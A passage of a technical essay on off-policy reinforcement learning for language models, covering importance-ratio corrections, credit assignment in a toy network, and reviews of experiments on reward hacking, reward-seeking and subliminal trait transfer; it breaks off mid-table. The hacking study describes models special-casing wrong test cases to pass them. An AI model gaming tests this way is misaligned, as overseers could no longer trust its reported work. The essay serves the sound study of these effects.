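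Balancing the loss is also different from balancing the update. Suppose there are two one-token responses, a success with probability 0.37 and a failure with probability 0.000045. Their negative log-probabilities are about 1 and 10, so with equal and opposite advantages the failure contributes ten times as much to the uncorrected loss. But the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.63 for the success and almost 1 for the failure, so the failure's update is only about 1.6 times as large.

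ASymPO divides these gradients by 1 and 10, giving 0.63 and 0.10. It is in effect another way to weaken the penalty on failures that have become unlikely, but the penalty fades slowly. At a probability of one in a million, the multiplier is still 0.07 for both failures and successes. If μ took the action a tenth of the time, the full ratio would give either sample a multiplier of only 0.00001. ASymPO therefore keeps much more of the credit for rare successes and of the penalty on rare failures than the full ratio does.

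The experiments trained three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on 4,000 MATH problems with asynchronous generation. Training with the uncorrected loss collapsed on all three. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks for the methods that did not collapse, including one that multiplies the advantage of every failure by 0.2.

| Model | GRPO, with μ's probabilities | ASymPO | Failures weighted 0.2 |
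|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.5 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 45.1 | 45.5 |

The fixed weight came within about 2 points of ASymPO in every comparison and slightly beat it on the largest model. Reducing the weight on failures seems to have been enough to prevent collapse in these runs, and exact balance added little. But a fixed-weight penalty never fades, so the result may not hold for longer training or older data. ASymPO also cannot measure how far π has moved from μ, because it doesn't use μ's probabilities.

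### A harmless ratio after text that π would not write

All the token-level rules so far are based on each token's own ratio. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found that such rules miss the tokens that do the most damage when the data is very old. They generated one large batch of responses and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on it for 1,024 updates before generating the next.

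With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the importance ratio, clipping removed a growing share of the tokens and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. When the lower limit is zero, PPO's clipping never removes tokens from failed responses. Before the collapse, the average ratio of those tokens fell sharply, as repeated updates lowered the probability of the same old failed responses.

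In failed responses, Tian and colleagues marked every token whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Removing only these tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, because their tiny multipliers already gave them little effect. Removing the unmarked tokens after the first marked one did prevent it, even though their ratios were larger and often unremarkable.

The explanation concerns the text before a token, its *prefix*. The ratio for reaching a position is the product of all the earlier ratios:

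$$R_{t-1}=\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho_j=\frac{\pi(\text{prefix})}{\mu(\text{prefix})}.$$

One tiny ratio makes the cumulative product of token ratios tiny at every later position, unless large ratios offset it. Token-level GRPO leaves this product out, so it keeps training on tokens that follow a prefix π now almost never generates. Tian and colleagues call this *prefix-support mismatch*.

The mismatch between a token's own ratio and the ratio that includes its prefix can be arbitrarily large, even in a two-token response. Suppose the sampling policy μ begins with token c half the time, while the target policy π does so once in 100,000 attempts. After c, both policies always write h, and the response c, h is a failure. The first token has a ratio of 0.00002, but the second has a ratio of exactly 1, so a token-level rule gives the second token full weight. Including the prefix would reduce that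 weight by a factor of 50,000, to 0.00002.

The proof measures the mismatch with the *chi-square divergence*, which is zero when two distributions agree. Here the distributions are over positions in the text, reached either as often as μ reaches them or as often as π does. The divergence is at least

$$\frac{\lambda\,m\,(1-r)^2}{r},$$

where m is μ's probability of c, r is the first token's ratio, and λ is the share of the training weight on second tokens. With λ and m both at one half, the bound is about 12,500, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero. The second token's ratio stays at 1 throughout.

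This construction shows the mismatch but does not show that it causes harm, because h has a probability of 1 after c, so its log-probability gradient is zero and training on it changes nothing. If both policies instead chose h half the time after c, its ratio would still be 1, but with an advantage of −1, each draw of the failed response would lower h's logit by 0.5. Including the prefix weight would reduce that change to 0.00001.

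Even the larger push matters only because a language model shares its weights across prefixes, since π itself almost never writes c.

The evidence of actual harm therefore comes from the masking experiment, whose result may have another explanation. The later tokens greatly outnumber the marked ones, so removing the later tokens also removes much more of the total penalty on failed responses than removing the marked ones does. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from failed responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

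The prefix weights that *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proposes would be a more direct but noisier remedy. Mu-GRPO, by Tian and colleagues, uses a cruder rule. It drops a failed response from the update if any token has a ratio below 0.0001, but keeps successful responses regardless of their prefixes. Its ratio limits are 0 and 5.

### Training on data that is a thousand updates old

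Five models were trained for 4,096 updates each. Standard GRPO generated new responses every 4 updates. The other two methods in the table did so every 1,024 updates, or four times in the whole run. Each cell gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and total training time.

| Model | GRPO, every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6 (22.7 h) | 18.3 (19.3 h) | 22.9 (18.6 h) |
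| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 (23.7 h) | 41.8 (17.9 h) | 48.0 (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 (20.5 h) | 25.5 (13.3 h) | 29.7 (12.4 h) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 (58.2 h) | 41.2 (23.6 h) | 48.2 (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 (61.9 h) | 60.2 (54.5 h) | 68.6 (51.3 h) |

Mu-GRPO recovered most or all of the accuracy that GRPO lost on old data, and was faster than standard GRPO on every model, with an average speedup of 1.5 times. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks reported in the table. This raises every method's scores somewhat and can hide a decline near the end of a run.

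On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising the threshold for dropping a failure from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the average score from 48.0 to 45.2, so failures that have become only moderately unlikely are still useful evidence. Removing the upper limit of 5 on the weights instead reduced the average to 43.6. PPO's formula applies that limit only to successes, which suggests that very large weights on successes can also do harm. Generating responses only once, at the start, gave an average of 45.7.

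The rule usually removed few tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it dropped 15 per cent of tokens during the first 1,024 updates and less than 0.4 per cent in each later stage. On Qwen3-8B, the only model where Mu-GRPO fell behind standard GRPO, the share rose from 0.8 per cent in the second stage to 4.7 per cent in the last. As training went on, more of that model's old failed responses had almost no probability under π, so it may have needed fresh responses more often.

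## Which of the current network's computations receive the credit?

Ratios, caps and masks set how much each sampled token counts, but they don't determine which parts of the network change. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly by using a hint. Rewarding the answer could strengthen its use of hints or the arithmetic that would have produced the same number. Both changes would make the answer more likely on this prompt, but they would lead to different behaviour on prompts without hints.

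Alex Turner's influential *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that in policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. In one example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The network is presumably processing the rubbish at that moment, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". Thoughts about the button played no part, so the reward doesn't strengthen them. Turner concluded that systems trained this way will probably not come to value reward as their main goal.

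The first version of the essay said that reward reinforces "antecedent computations". In November 2022, Turner added a note that this is not true in general, and rewrote parts of the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A footnote offers a weaker reading of the original claim, in which updates depend on the network's existing weights and extend the concepts it already has. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves can learn to run from large furry animals after one frightening encounter with a bear.

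The stronger reading came up again in 2025 with *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an experiment in which training a model only on honest code could still make it cheat more. In *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a discussion of the result, a commenter distinguished the claim that the reasoning a model writes before its answer affects how it generalises from the claim that the internal process that produced those tokens does.

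The commenter argued that the experiment tests the claim about written reasoning, whereas Turner's 2022 essay is closer to the claim about internal processes. The gradient favours whichever computation most easily makes the same tokens more likely, which could differ from the one that produced them. The commenter still expected the claim about internal processes to be largely true.

### Two features and one action

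A network with two internal features, f₁ and f₂, is enough to test the claim. It takes an action with probability

$$p=\sigma(w_1f_1+w_2f_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where σ, the *sigmoid*, turns any number into a probability. Suppose both features are on, with a value of 1, and the weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3. The network then takes the action with probability 0.953. Only the second feature is responsible, since switching off the first changes nothing and switching off the second lowers the probability to 0.5.

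The log-probability gradient with respect to each weight is

$$\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial w_i}=(1-p)\,f_i,$$

which is 0.047 for both. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, each weight rises by that amount. The first feature had no influence on the choice, but now it has some. On an input where it is the only feature switched on, the probability of the action rises from 0.5 to 0.512.

The formula contains the feature's activity but not its current weight, so the update to the last layer credits every feature that was active when the network acted, including any that opposed the action. If w₁ were −1, the update would raise it by as much as it raises w₂, and its feature would oppose the action less strongly.

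Earlier layers work differently. Let each feature be an input times an upstream weight, f₁ = u₁x₁ and f₂ = u₂x₂, with all four of these numbers equal to 1. The gradient for an upstream weight is

$$\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial u_i}=(1-p)\,w_i\,x_i.$$

This time the gradient depends on the outgoing weight. It is 0 for u₁ and 0.142 for u₂, because backpropagation reaches each feature through its current outgoing weight. If that weight were negative, the update would move the feature's upstream weight in the direction that shrinks the feature.

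For a small step, we can add up each weight's contribution to the change in the action's logit. The contributions of w₁, w₂, u₁ and u₂ are in the ratio 1:1:0:9, so ten-elevenths of the change comes through the feature that caused the choice. Turner's claim is a good approximation for this network, but it would be less accurate if the feature started with less influence. With w₂ = 1, the feature's share of the change would be two-thirds.

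The difference also grows. After one update, the outgoing weights are 0.047 and 3.047, so the next upstream gradient is 64 times as large for the second feature as for the first.

### Can an unused computation gain credit?

Commenters on *Reward is not the optimization target* disagreed about a case like w₁. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, notices that the reward depends on its behaviour, and considers whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent initially decides not to, becoming slightly more inclined to try would raise its expected reward, so training should push it that way.

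Quintin Pope replied that a policy gradient doesn't look ahead like this, and that if the agent never explores the decision to pursue reward, there is no gradient towards it. Matthew "Vaniver" Gray objected that a parameter controlling how much the agent pursues reward should receive a gradient anyway.

The two-feature network supports part of each position. If an unused feature is on, its outgoing weight can receive a gradient before the feature has influenced any action. The weights that compute the feature receive no gradient until that outgoing weight moves away from zero. But Pope's objection is stronger when the action is writing a word, because a policy gradient can't reward a word that hasn't been sampled.

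Turner added that existing habits can leave little gradient to strengthen a new computation, an effect called *gradient starvation*. If an agent already grabs every lollipop it sees, training does little to reinforce another reason to grab one. In the example, the factor 1 − p causes this effect. With both features on and w₁ at zero, the gradient for w₁ is 0.5 if w₂ is 0, 0.047 if w₂ is 3, and 0.0025 if w₂ is 6. The same factor multiplies the gradient for w₂, so even the computation that makes an action nearly certain receives little further credit for it.

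### When the behaviour policy's reason is absent

Now suppose the second feature is on only when the prompt contains a hint. A copy of the network receives the hint and takes the action with probability 0.953. The trainer then removes the hint and updates the current network on the same action, so x₂ and f₂ are both zero.

| Prompt used in the update | Probability of the action | Gradient for w₁ | Gradient for w₂ | Gradient for u₁ | Gradient for u₂ |
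|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.142 |
| Without the hint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

However large the reward, all the credit goes to the feature that played no part in the choice, rather than the one that caused it. The credited feature's gradient is also ten times as large as before, because the network is much less likely to take the action without the hint. One update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of the action without the hint from 0.5 to 0.62.

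This may be what the trainer wants, since the model now takes the rewarded action without help. But the first feature could be any feature that happens to be on, including one that represents something irrelevant, such as the prompt's formatting. If it is also on in prompts where the action fails, training on those failures pushes w₁ back down. Training on many prompts can therefore remove credit that an irrelevant feature received by accident, but it can't give credit to a feature that is never on.

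The size of this problem should depend on why the data is off-policy. It should be smallest when the data comes from a copy of the network that is a few updates old, or from the same network running on different software, because both compute nearly the same features from the same text. Removing a hint should cause a larger problem, because it switches features off even though the weights are unchanged. The problem should be largest when the data comes from a human or another model, because they may have acted for reasons that the trained network has no features for. The gradient then passes through whatever the network uses to predict the action. This ordering follows from the formula and concerns only where the credit goes. A small numerical mismatch can still ruin training, as it did in the VeXact comparison.

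### Measuring credit by its effect on other inputs

Nobody can list the features of a network with billions of weights and check each one. A more practical method is to train on one input and see how behaviour changes on another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the formula for a small policy-gradient step on response y to prompt x:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

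Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and y′ is a response to another prompt x′. The dot marks the *inner product* of the two log-probability gradients, which multiplies them weight by weight and adds the results. The product is positive if changing the weights to make y more likely also makes y′ more likely, negative if it makes y′ less likely, and zero if the changes don't affect y′ or their effects on it cancel out.

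In the three-action softmax with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the gradient for A is (0.8, −0.7, −0.1) and the gradient for C is (−0.2, −0.7, 0.9). Their inner product is +0.24, so rewarding A also makes C more likely. This happens because the update takes so much probability from B.

For the two-feature network, the table gives the inner product, taken over all four weights, between the trained action and the same action on three test inputs.

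| Features on in the test input | Trained with the hint | Trained without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 0.022 | 0 |
| Both | 0.025 | 0.024 |

Training with the hint and training without it both make the action more likely when both features are on, by almost the same amount. When only the first feature is on, training without the hint has a much larger effect than training with it. Training without the hint has no effect when only the second feature is on.

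Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, separates the contributions of the last layer and the earlier ones. A language model turns the text so far into a feature vector φ, which a final matrix W turns into logits. The *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how training on one text changes the logits for another, is

$$K=\langle\phi,\phi'\rangle\,I+W\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\theta}\Big(\frac{\partial\phi'}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}W^\top.$$

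The angle brackets denote an inner product, I is the identity matrix, and θ stands for the weights that compute the features. The part from training W depends only on how much the two feature vectors overlap. The part from training everything upstream contains W twice, once for each text. In the two-feature network with both features on, the part from W is 2, with 1 each from w₁ and w₂. The upstream part is 9, which is w₂ squared and comes from u₂.

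Tomihari measured the average similarity between the feature vectors of different samples in two small language models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If two texts' feature vectors overlap positively, the last layer's part of an update on one text also raises the sampled token's score more than any other token's in the second text, regardless of that text's content.

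Tomihari uses this result to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident. On-policy, the sampled tokens tend to be ones that the model already makes likely, and the update makes them more likely in other contexts too. But the proof doesn't depend on which policy sampled the token. With off-policy data, the same part of the update would make the behaviour policy's tokens more likely in other contexts, including tokens that the current network doesn't already make likely.

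### Do these effects matter in large models?

*ExPO* (2025), a paper on training models with their own explanations of correct answers, argues that gradients from different problems usually have negligible inner products. The gradients have billions of dimensions, so they are unlikely to align unless the questions and the reasoning are very similar.

Nguyen and colleagues found that updates on some problems substantially affected the model's responses to others. Calculating the inner products directly required too much computation, so they stored four responses per prompt from the base model and tracked the probabilities of those responses during training. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama 3.2 model on maths problems. As training went on, each update caused larger changes outside its own batch, and the stored correct solutions became less likely. Accuracy on a single attempt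 improved, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model.

They interpret the growing changes as a sign that gradients were becoming more alike across problems. Longer gradients would also produce larger changes, so the measurement doesn't isolate similarity. It is still evidence against ignoring the effects, because many small inner products can add up over a batch and a training run.

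### What the importance ratio can and cannot change

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests, uses a version of this analysis by Ren and Sutherland for a single predicted token. The change in log-probabilities on a test prompt is the product of three factors: a term that converts changes in logits to changes in log-probabilities, the kernel linking the test prompt to the training prompt, and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logits.

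For a ratio-weighted policy gradient, that last factor is

$$-\,w(a)\,A(a)\,\big(e_a-\pi\big),$$

where e_a − π is the softmax's log-probability gradient with respect to the logits, as in the three-action example. The behaviour policy μ affects this expression through the action it chose, the reward that followed and the ratio w = π/μ. Its internal computations don't appear. The points that follow are derivations from this formula, not experimental findings.

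An importance ratio changes the size of a sampled action's gradient but not its direction. In the hint example, the ratio is 0.5/0.953, or about 0.52, which reduces the gradient for w₁ from 0.5 to 0.26 and leaves the gradient for w₂ at zero. Truncation, masking and clipping also multiply the gradient by a nonnegative number, so they can't give credit to the missing feature either.

Two behaviour policies that compute the same probabilities in different ways therefore produce the same update on average, and exactly the same update if they sample the same actions. Suppose one model calculates the answer to a sum and another has memorised it, and both write only the answer, with the same probability. The trainer receives the same data and computes the same ratios from both, so a correction based only on probabilities cannot reinforce the calculation in one case and the memory in the other.

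The ratio can still change the direction of the total update from a batch, because it changes how much each sample counts. In the earlier three-action example with no baseline, the uncorrected average was (+0.30, −0.25, −0.05) and the corrected one was (−0.06, +0.14, −0.08). These point about 136 degrees apart, although the ratio only rescaled each sample's gradient. If different samples depend on different computations in the current network, reweighting them shifts credit between those computations.

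Giving each token its own ratio can also change the direction of a single response's total gradient, because some tokens then count for more than others. One ratio for the whole response can change only the gradient's length.

Score centering, the method of Marek and Ryabinin, changes the direction of a sample's gradient by subtracting a vector from it. But that vector is an average of the current network's log-probability gradients, so it contains no information about how the behaviour policy reached its choice.

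If μ covers every action that π might take, the exact ratio gives each weight the same average credit as on-policy training would. Suppose the action in the hint example earns 1 and not acting earns 0. The hinted copy acts with probability 0.953, and each success contributes 0.262 to w₁ after the ratio is applied, so the average is 0.25. The network would receive the same average if it chose without the hint. The ratio therefore assigns credit according to the current network's own situation, not the behaviour policy's reason for acting.

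### Written reasoning is part of the data

When a language model reasons in words before answering, the trainer can see some of its reasons. The words are tokens, so the update treats them as actions, like any other tokens. The 2026 notes *llm rl variance*, on Eric Jang's website, explain that these tokens usually share the single advantage of the complete answer.

Suppose a response contains 200 tokens of reasoning about whether to cheat on a coding test, concludes with a decision not to, and ends with 20 tokens of honest code. If the response has a positive advantage, the uncorrected update raises the log-probability of all 220 tokens, including the tokens about cheating. The commenter's claim about written reasoning is easier to defend than the claim about internal processes because the gradient acts directly on the written words.

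The current network can learn the behaviour policy's stated reasons, even if it would rarely have generated them itself, but it may not learn the real ones. For example, if the behaviour policy recognised an answer from memory and then wrote a plausible derivation, the update reinforces the derivation.

Written reasoning also changes which features are on later in the response. Suppose the hinted copy writes that the answer is probably 17 and then checks it. When the current network trains on this response without the hint, it has to predict the first mention of 17 from the question alone. After that, 17 is in the text the network reads, so features that respond to a proposed answer can be on. The update can then credit checking that answer, although it can't credit reading the hint.

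Token-wise importance ratios treat these two steps differently. If the current network would almost never propose 17 without the hint, the ratio for that token is tiny, and the update barely reinforces it. Once 17 is in the text, the current network may continue in much the same way as the policy that sampled the response, with ratios near 1. It would then learn to work from 17 while receiving almost no credit for proposing it. A single ratio for the whole response would weaken the reinforcement of both steps. This follows from the gap between token and prefix ratios that Tian and colleagues described, although their experiments didn't examine stated reasons.

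### Can training produce a computation that pursues reward?

Critics of Turner's essay object that a training method with no goal of its own can still produce a network that pursues reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by just trying to complete its task. He would therefore usually expect gradient descent to select for reward-seeking over time.

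A related objection concerns learning inside the trained network. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and which lever gives a reward sometimes changes. A network without memory learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after the change, until further training corrects it. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn a rule of switching levers after a few failures, and it can follow this rule even when its weights no longer change. A policy gradient can train such a rule, although the update only raises and lowers the probabilities of sampled actions.

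The lever example is consistent with the two-feature calculation. The network's inputs include past rewards, so the features that track them can be on, and the weights that use those features can receive credit when switching levers is rewarded. The example also shows that a network trained with REINFORCE may contain a plan to obtain reward, even though REINFORCE itself contains none.

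## What do experiments show about learning from actions the model did not choose?

In the two-feature network, removing a hint before the update moved all the credit to a feature that had played no part in the choice. The closest experiment in a large language model is to change the prompt between generation and training, then see how the model behaves. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) did this with a prompt that encouraged cheating. Although they trained the model only on honest solutions, it cheated more afterwards.

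### Honest solutions that increased cheating

Each task was a short coding problem with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test, so the model can pass it only by writing a special case for those exact inputs, which counts as a *hack* in the study.

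GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote solutions under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. The instruction was to pass the tests, even by special-casing them, or get no reward. A second language model judged 28 per cent of the solutions to be hacks. Azarbal and colleagues then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks. Manual checks found two or three hacks that the second model had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.

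They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in one run with the cheating prompt and another with the prompt removed. They call removing the prompt *re-contextualisation*. Both runs were supervised training on successes, so they correspond to the uncorrected update with a weight of 1 on every example. In the run without the prompt, the behaviour policy was the model with the cheating prompt, and the current policy was the same model without it.

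On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt hacked less than before, while the model trained without it hacked significantly more. The second model's hack rate was close to that of a model trained entirely on hacks with the prompt in place.

A commenter objected to this last comparison because a model that sees the prompt next to every hack can learn to follow instructions rather than to hack in general. Training on hacks without the prompt is a fairer comparison, and it produced the most hacking. The objection doesn't affect the main result, which comes from comparing two runs on the same honest solutions.

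### What the honest solutions carried with them

GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning before each solution, and the training examples included that reasoning. According to the judge, 50 per cent of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent identified a test as wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the model considered adding a condition to work around the wrong test, then wrote the honest function anyway. Most traces were less suspicious than that one. In a random sample of ten, Azarbal counted two as suspicious and one as borderline.

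The proposed explanation is that training made the model more likely to think about passing tests without being asked, which often leads to hacks, while the honest solutions that followed this reasoning made hacking less likely. The net effect should then depend on how often a model hacked before training, and results on other models fit this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the prompt raised GPT-4o's hack rate but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started high. In every model, training without the prompt still led to more hacking than training with it.

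Azarbal and colleagues used the other models to test for a hidden signal, a statistical pattern in the text that only a model with the same origins would pick up. The effect appeared in those models too, so at least part of it probably comes from the readable text. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a hidden signal may also contribute.

The experiment lacks a control run on the code alone, with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose in that run, the written reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation. Azarbal says that separating suspicious reasoning from hidden transfer is important but difficult, because the reasoning may carry much of the hidden signal. She guessed that halving the share of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 per cent in the other models. She therefore expected something besides explicit talk of tests to matter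 in GPT-4o-mini.

Another objection is that the honest solutions that survive the filter may come mainly from problems that are hard to hack. On those problems, talking about the tests may be the closest the model can get to cheating, and training would reinforce that talk. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias. Even if the model hacks a problem 90 per cent of the time, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is honest.

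The study covers one coding task, though the effect first appeared in a multiple-choice version where the model picked between two finished programs and no judge was needed. It is also a small supervised experiment, with no failures, baseline or repeated sampling. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism almost certainly isn't why frontier models hack today.

The experiment is good evidence that training can reinforce the reasons a model writes down, even when the final answer goes against them. It measures behaviour, so it can't show which internal computations changed. Alex Turner, who had suggested that correct labels might still generalise badly, counted the result as a win for his view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. The result supports that view for written reasoning, but the view remains untested for internal computations that leave no trace in the text.

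### What a ratio between the two prompts would have done

An importance ratio would have divided the probability of each response without the cheating prompt by its probability with it. Suppose that suspicious reasoning appears in 20 per cent of honest responses with the prompt but only 2 per cent without it, and that honest solutions are equally common in both cases. The average ratio is 0.1 for suspicious responses and about 1.2 for the rest. After weighting, suspicious responses make up 2 per cent of the data, as they would if the model had written everything without the prompt.

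The corrected update would therefore have been close, on average, to training the model on its own honest solutions under the neutral prompt, so the increase in hacking should have shrunk or disappeared. This is an inference from the formula. With 146 examples, a few large ratios could have made the result noisy.

Token-wise ratios would probably have had less effect because, as with the proposed answer of 17, they would be low mostly on the tokens that introduce the suspicious thought. The model could still learn how to continue from that thought.

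In later work, the group reversed the method by generating responses under a neutral prompt or one that discouraged misbehaviour, then training on them under a more permissive prompt, in some cases with GRPO. Azarbal reports that this reduced specification gaming, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, even when the test prompt encouraged misbehaviour. In one GRPO setting with a strong monitor, it also lowered reward compared with ordinary training.

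Azarbal mentions, without reporting a test, that her group recommended against importance sampling in this method. The formula suggests a reason for this advice. The method works by carrying behaviour from one prompt to another, and an exact ratio would remove that transfer. In the cheating experiment that transfer was the problem, so whether to correct for a changed prompt depends on whether the trainer wants the behaviour to carry over.

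### How a preference can travel through numbers

The hidden signal that Azarbal and colleagues tried to rule out is called *subliminal learning*, a term from 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues. In that work, a teacher model gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators. A student, which starts as the same model without the cat prompt, trains on the remaining outputs. In some cases, the student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

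A short calculation shows how unrelated data could carry a trait. Take two copies of a network, and let training change the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts. To first order, its own change Δ_S satisfies

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\Delta_T)^2\big]\ge 0,$$

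where η is the step size and the average is over the prompts and the original network's outputs. A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step that strengthened some trait, the student's step can't weaken that trait, to first order.

In the two-feature network, for example, suppose training raises the teacher's second weight from 3 to 3.1 and leaves the first at 0. The student imitates the teacher only on inputs where both features are on, and we adjust only its last-layer weights. The gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise equally, to 0.05 and 3.05. The student therefore picks up half of the teacher's change on inputs where only the second feature is on, even though it never trained on such inputs. The first feature also now affects the student's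 output slightly, though it never affected the teacher's.

This argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher changes only slightly, the student takes one small step, and the average is taken over the teacher's unfiltered outputs. If the starting weights differ, the same direction in parameter space can have an unrelated effect, so the guarantee fails. The argument also doesn't strictly cover the number experiments, where the teacher's trait came from a prompt instead of a change in weights.

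### Where the preference ends up in the student

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a common shortcut in fine-tuning. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an added product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank r limits how many directions the change can use, and α sets its scale. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences per dataset, with six datasets for most animals. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at a middle rank and weakened at high ones. The cat preference transferred best at rank 8 and the eagle preference at rank 64, while the dolphin preference didn't transfer at all. With full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, the effect disappeared. They also found subliminal learning in Gemma 3 but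 not in Llama 3.1.

The result also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in its answer when trained and tested with different system prompts. The "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" prompts each told the model that it was that assistant.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
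| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Each column has its highest value where the training and test prompts match. The other two values in each column are close to each other, except for a small gap under the Qwen prompt, so they probably reflect the test prompt more than transfer.

Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA changes on and off at individual token positions. Switching them on only at the "Qwen" tokens in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching them on everywhere else left very little. The changes that mattered at those tokens were in the feed-forward layers of the first half of the network, which process each token separately.

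This experiment comes much closer than the hacking experiment to measuring which computations get credit. A prompt about animals influenced the teacher's choice of numbers. The student never saw that prompt, and training attached the preference to the student's processing of "Qwen", a word in every training example. This explains why the preference faded under other prompts, which lacked that word. It also matches the prediction from the two-feature network that credit goes to whatever is active in the current network's own context.

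Nief and colleagues note that the adapters at different positions may interfere with each other, so another subset of tokens could still produce a strong effect even though the effect was weak without the "Qwen" tokens. The training was supervised, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on all weights might not show it. It is unclear what this implies for the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

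One earlier result comes close to testing a correction. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that transfer depended on *divergent tokens*, where the teacher and student predict different digits, and that dropping those tokens from training eliminated it. At those tokens, the student usually gives the teacher's digit a lower probability than the teacher did, so a masking rule based on the importance ratio would drop many of them too. But Schrodi and colleagues selected tokens by comparing predictions, not by a ratio threshold, and they worked with numbers, so the result may not apply to suspicious reasoning about code.

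### Does on-policy data change the model less?

The experiments so far test for one trait that the data was meant to carry, whereas studies of *forgetting* measure how much training on one task damages unrelated abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised training with GRPO on maths, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a simulated robot-control task. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss of old abilities, while supervised training made similar gains but lost old abilities.

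Unlike supervised training, GRPO samples from the current policy and makes failed responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the science task to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy's responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| External responses | Supervised training | SimPO |

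SimPO raises the probability of a good response relative to a bad one. Directly lowering the log-probability of external failures is simpler, but it was too unstable to train, as expected for a penalty that has no lower bound. The two methods in the top row caused little forgetting and the two in the bottom row caused more, so the source of the data mattered much more than whether the method used failures.

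Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their supervised data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
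|---|---|---|---|
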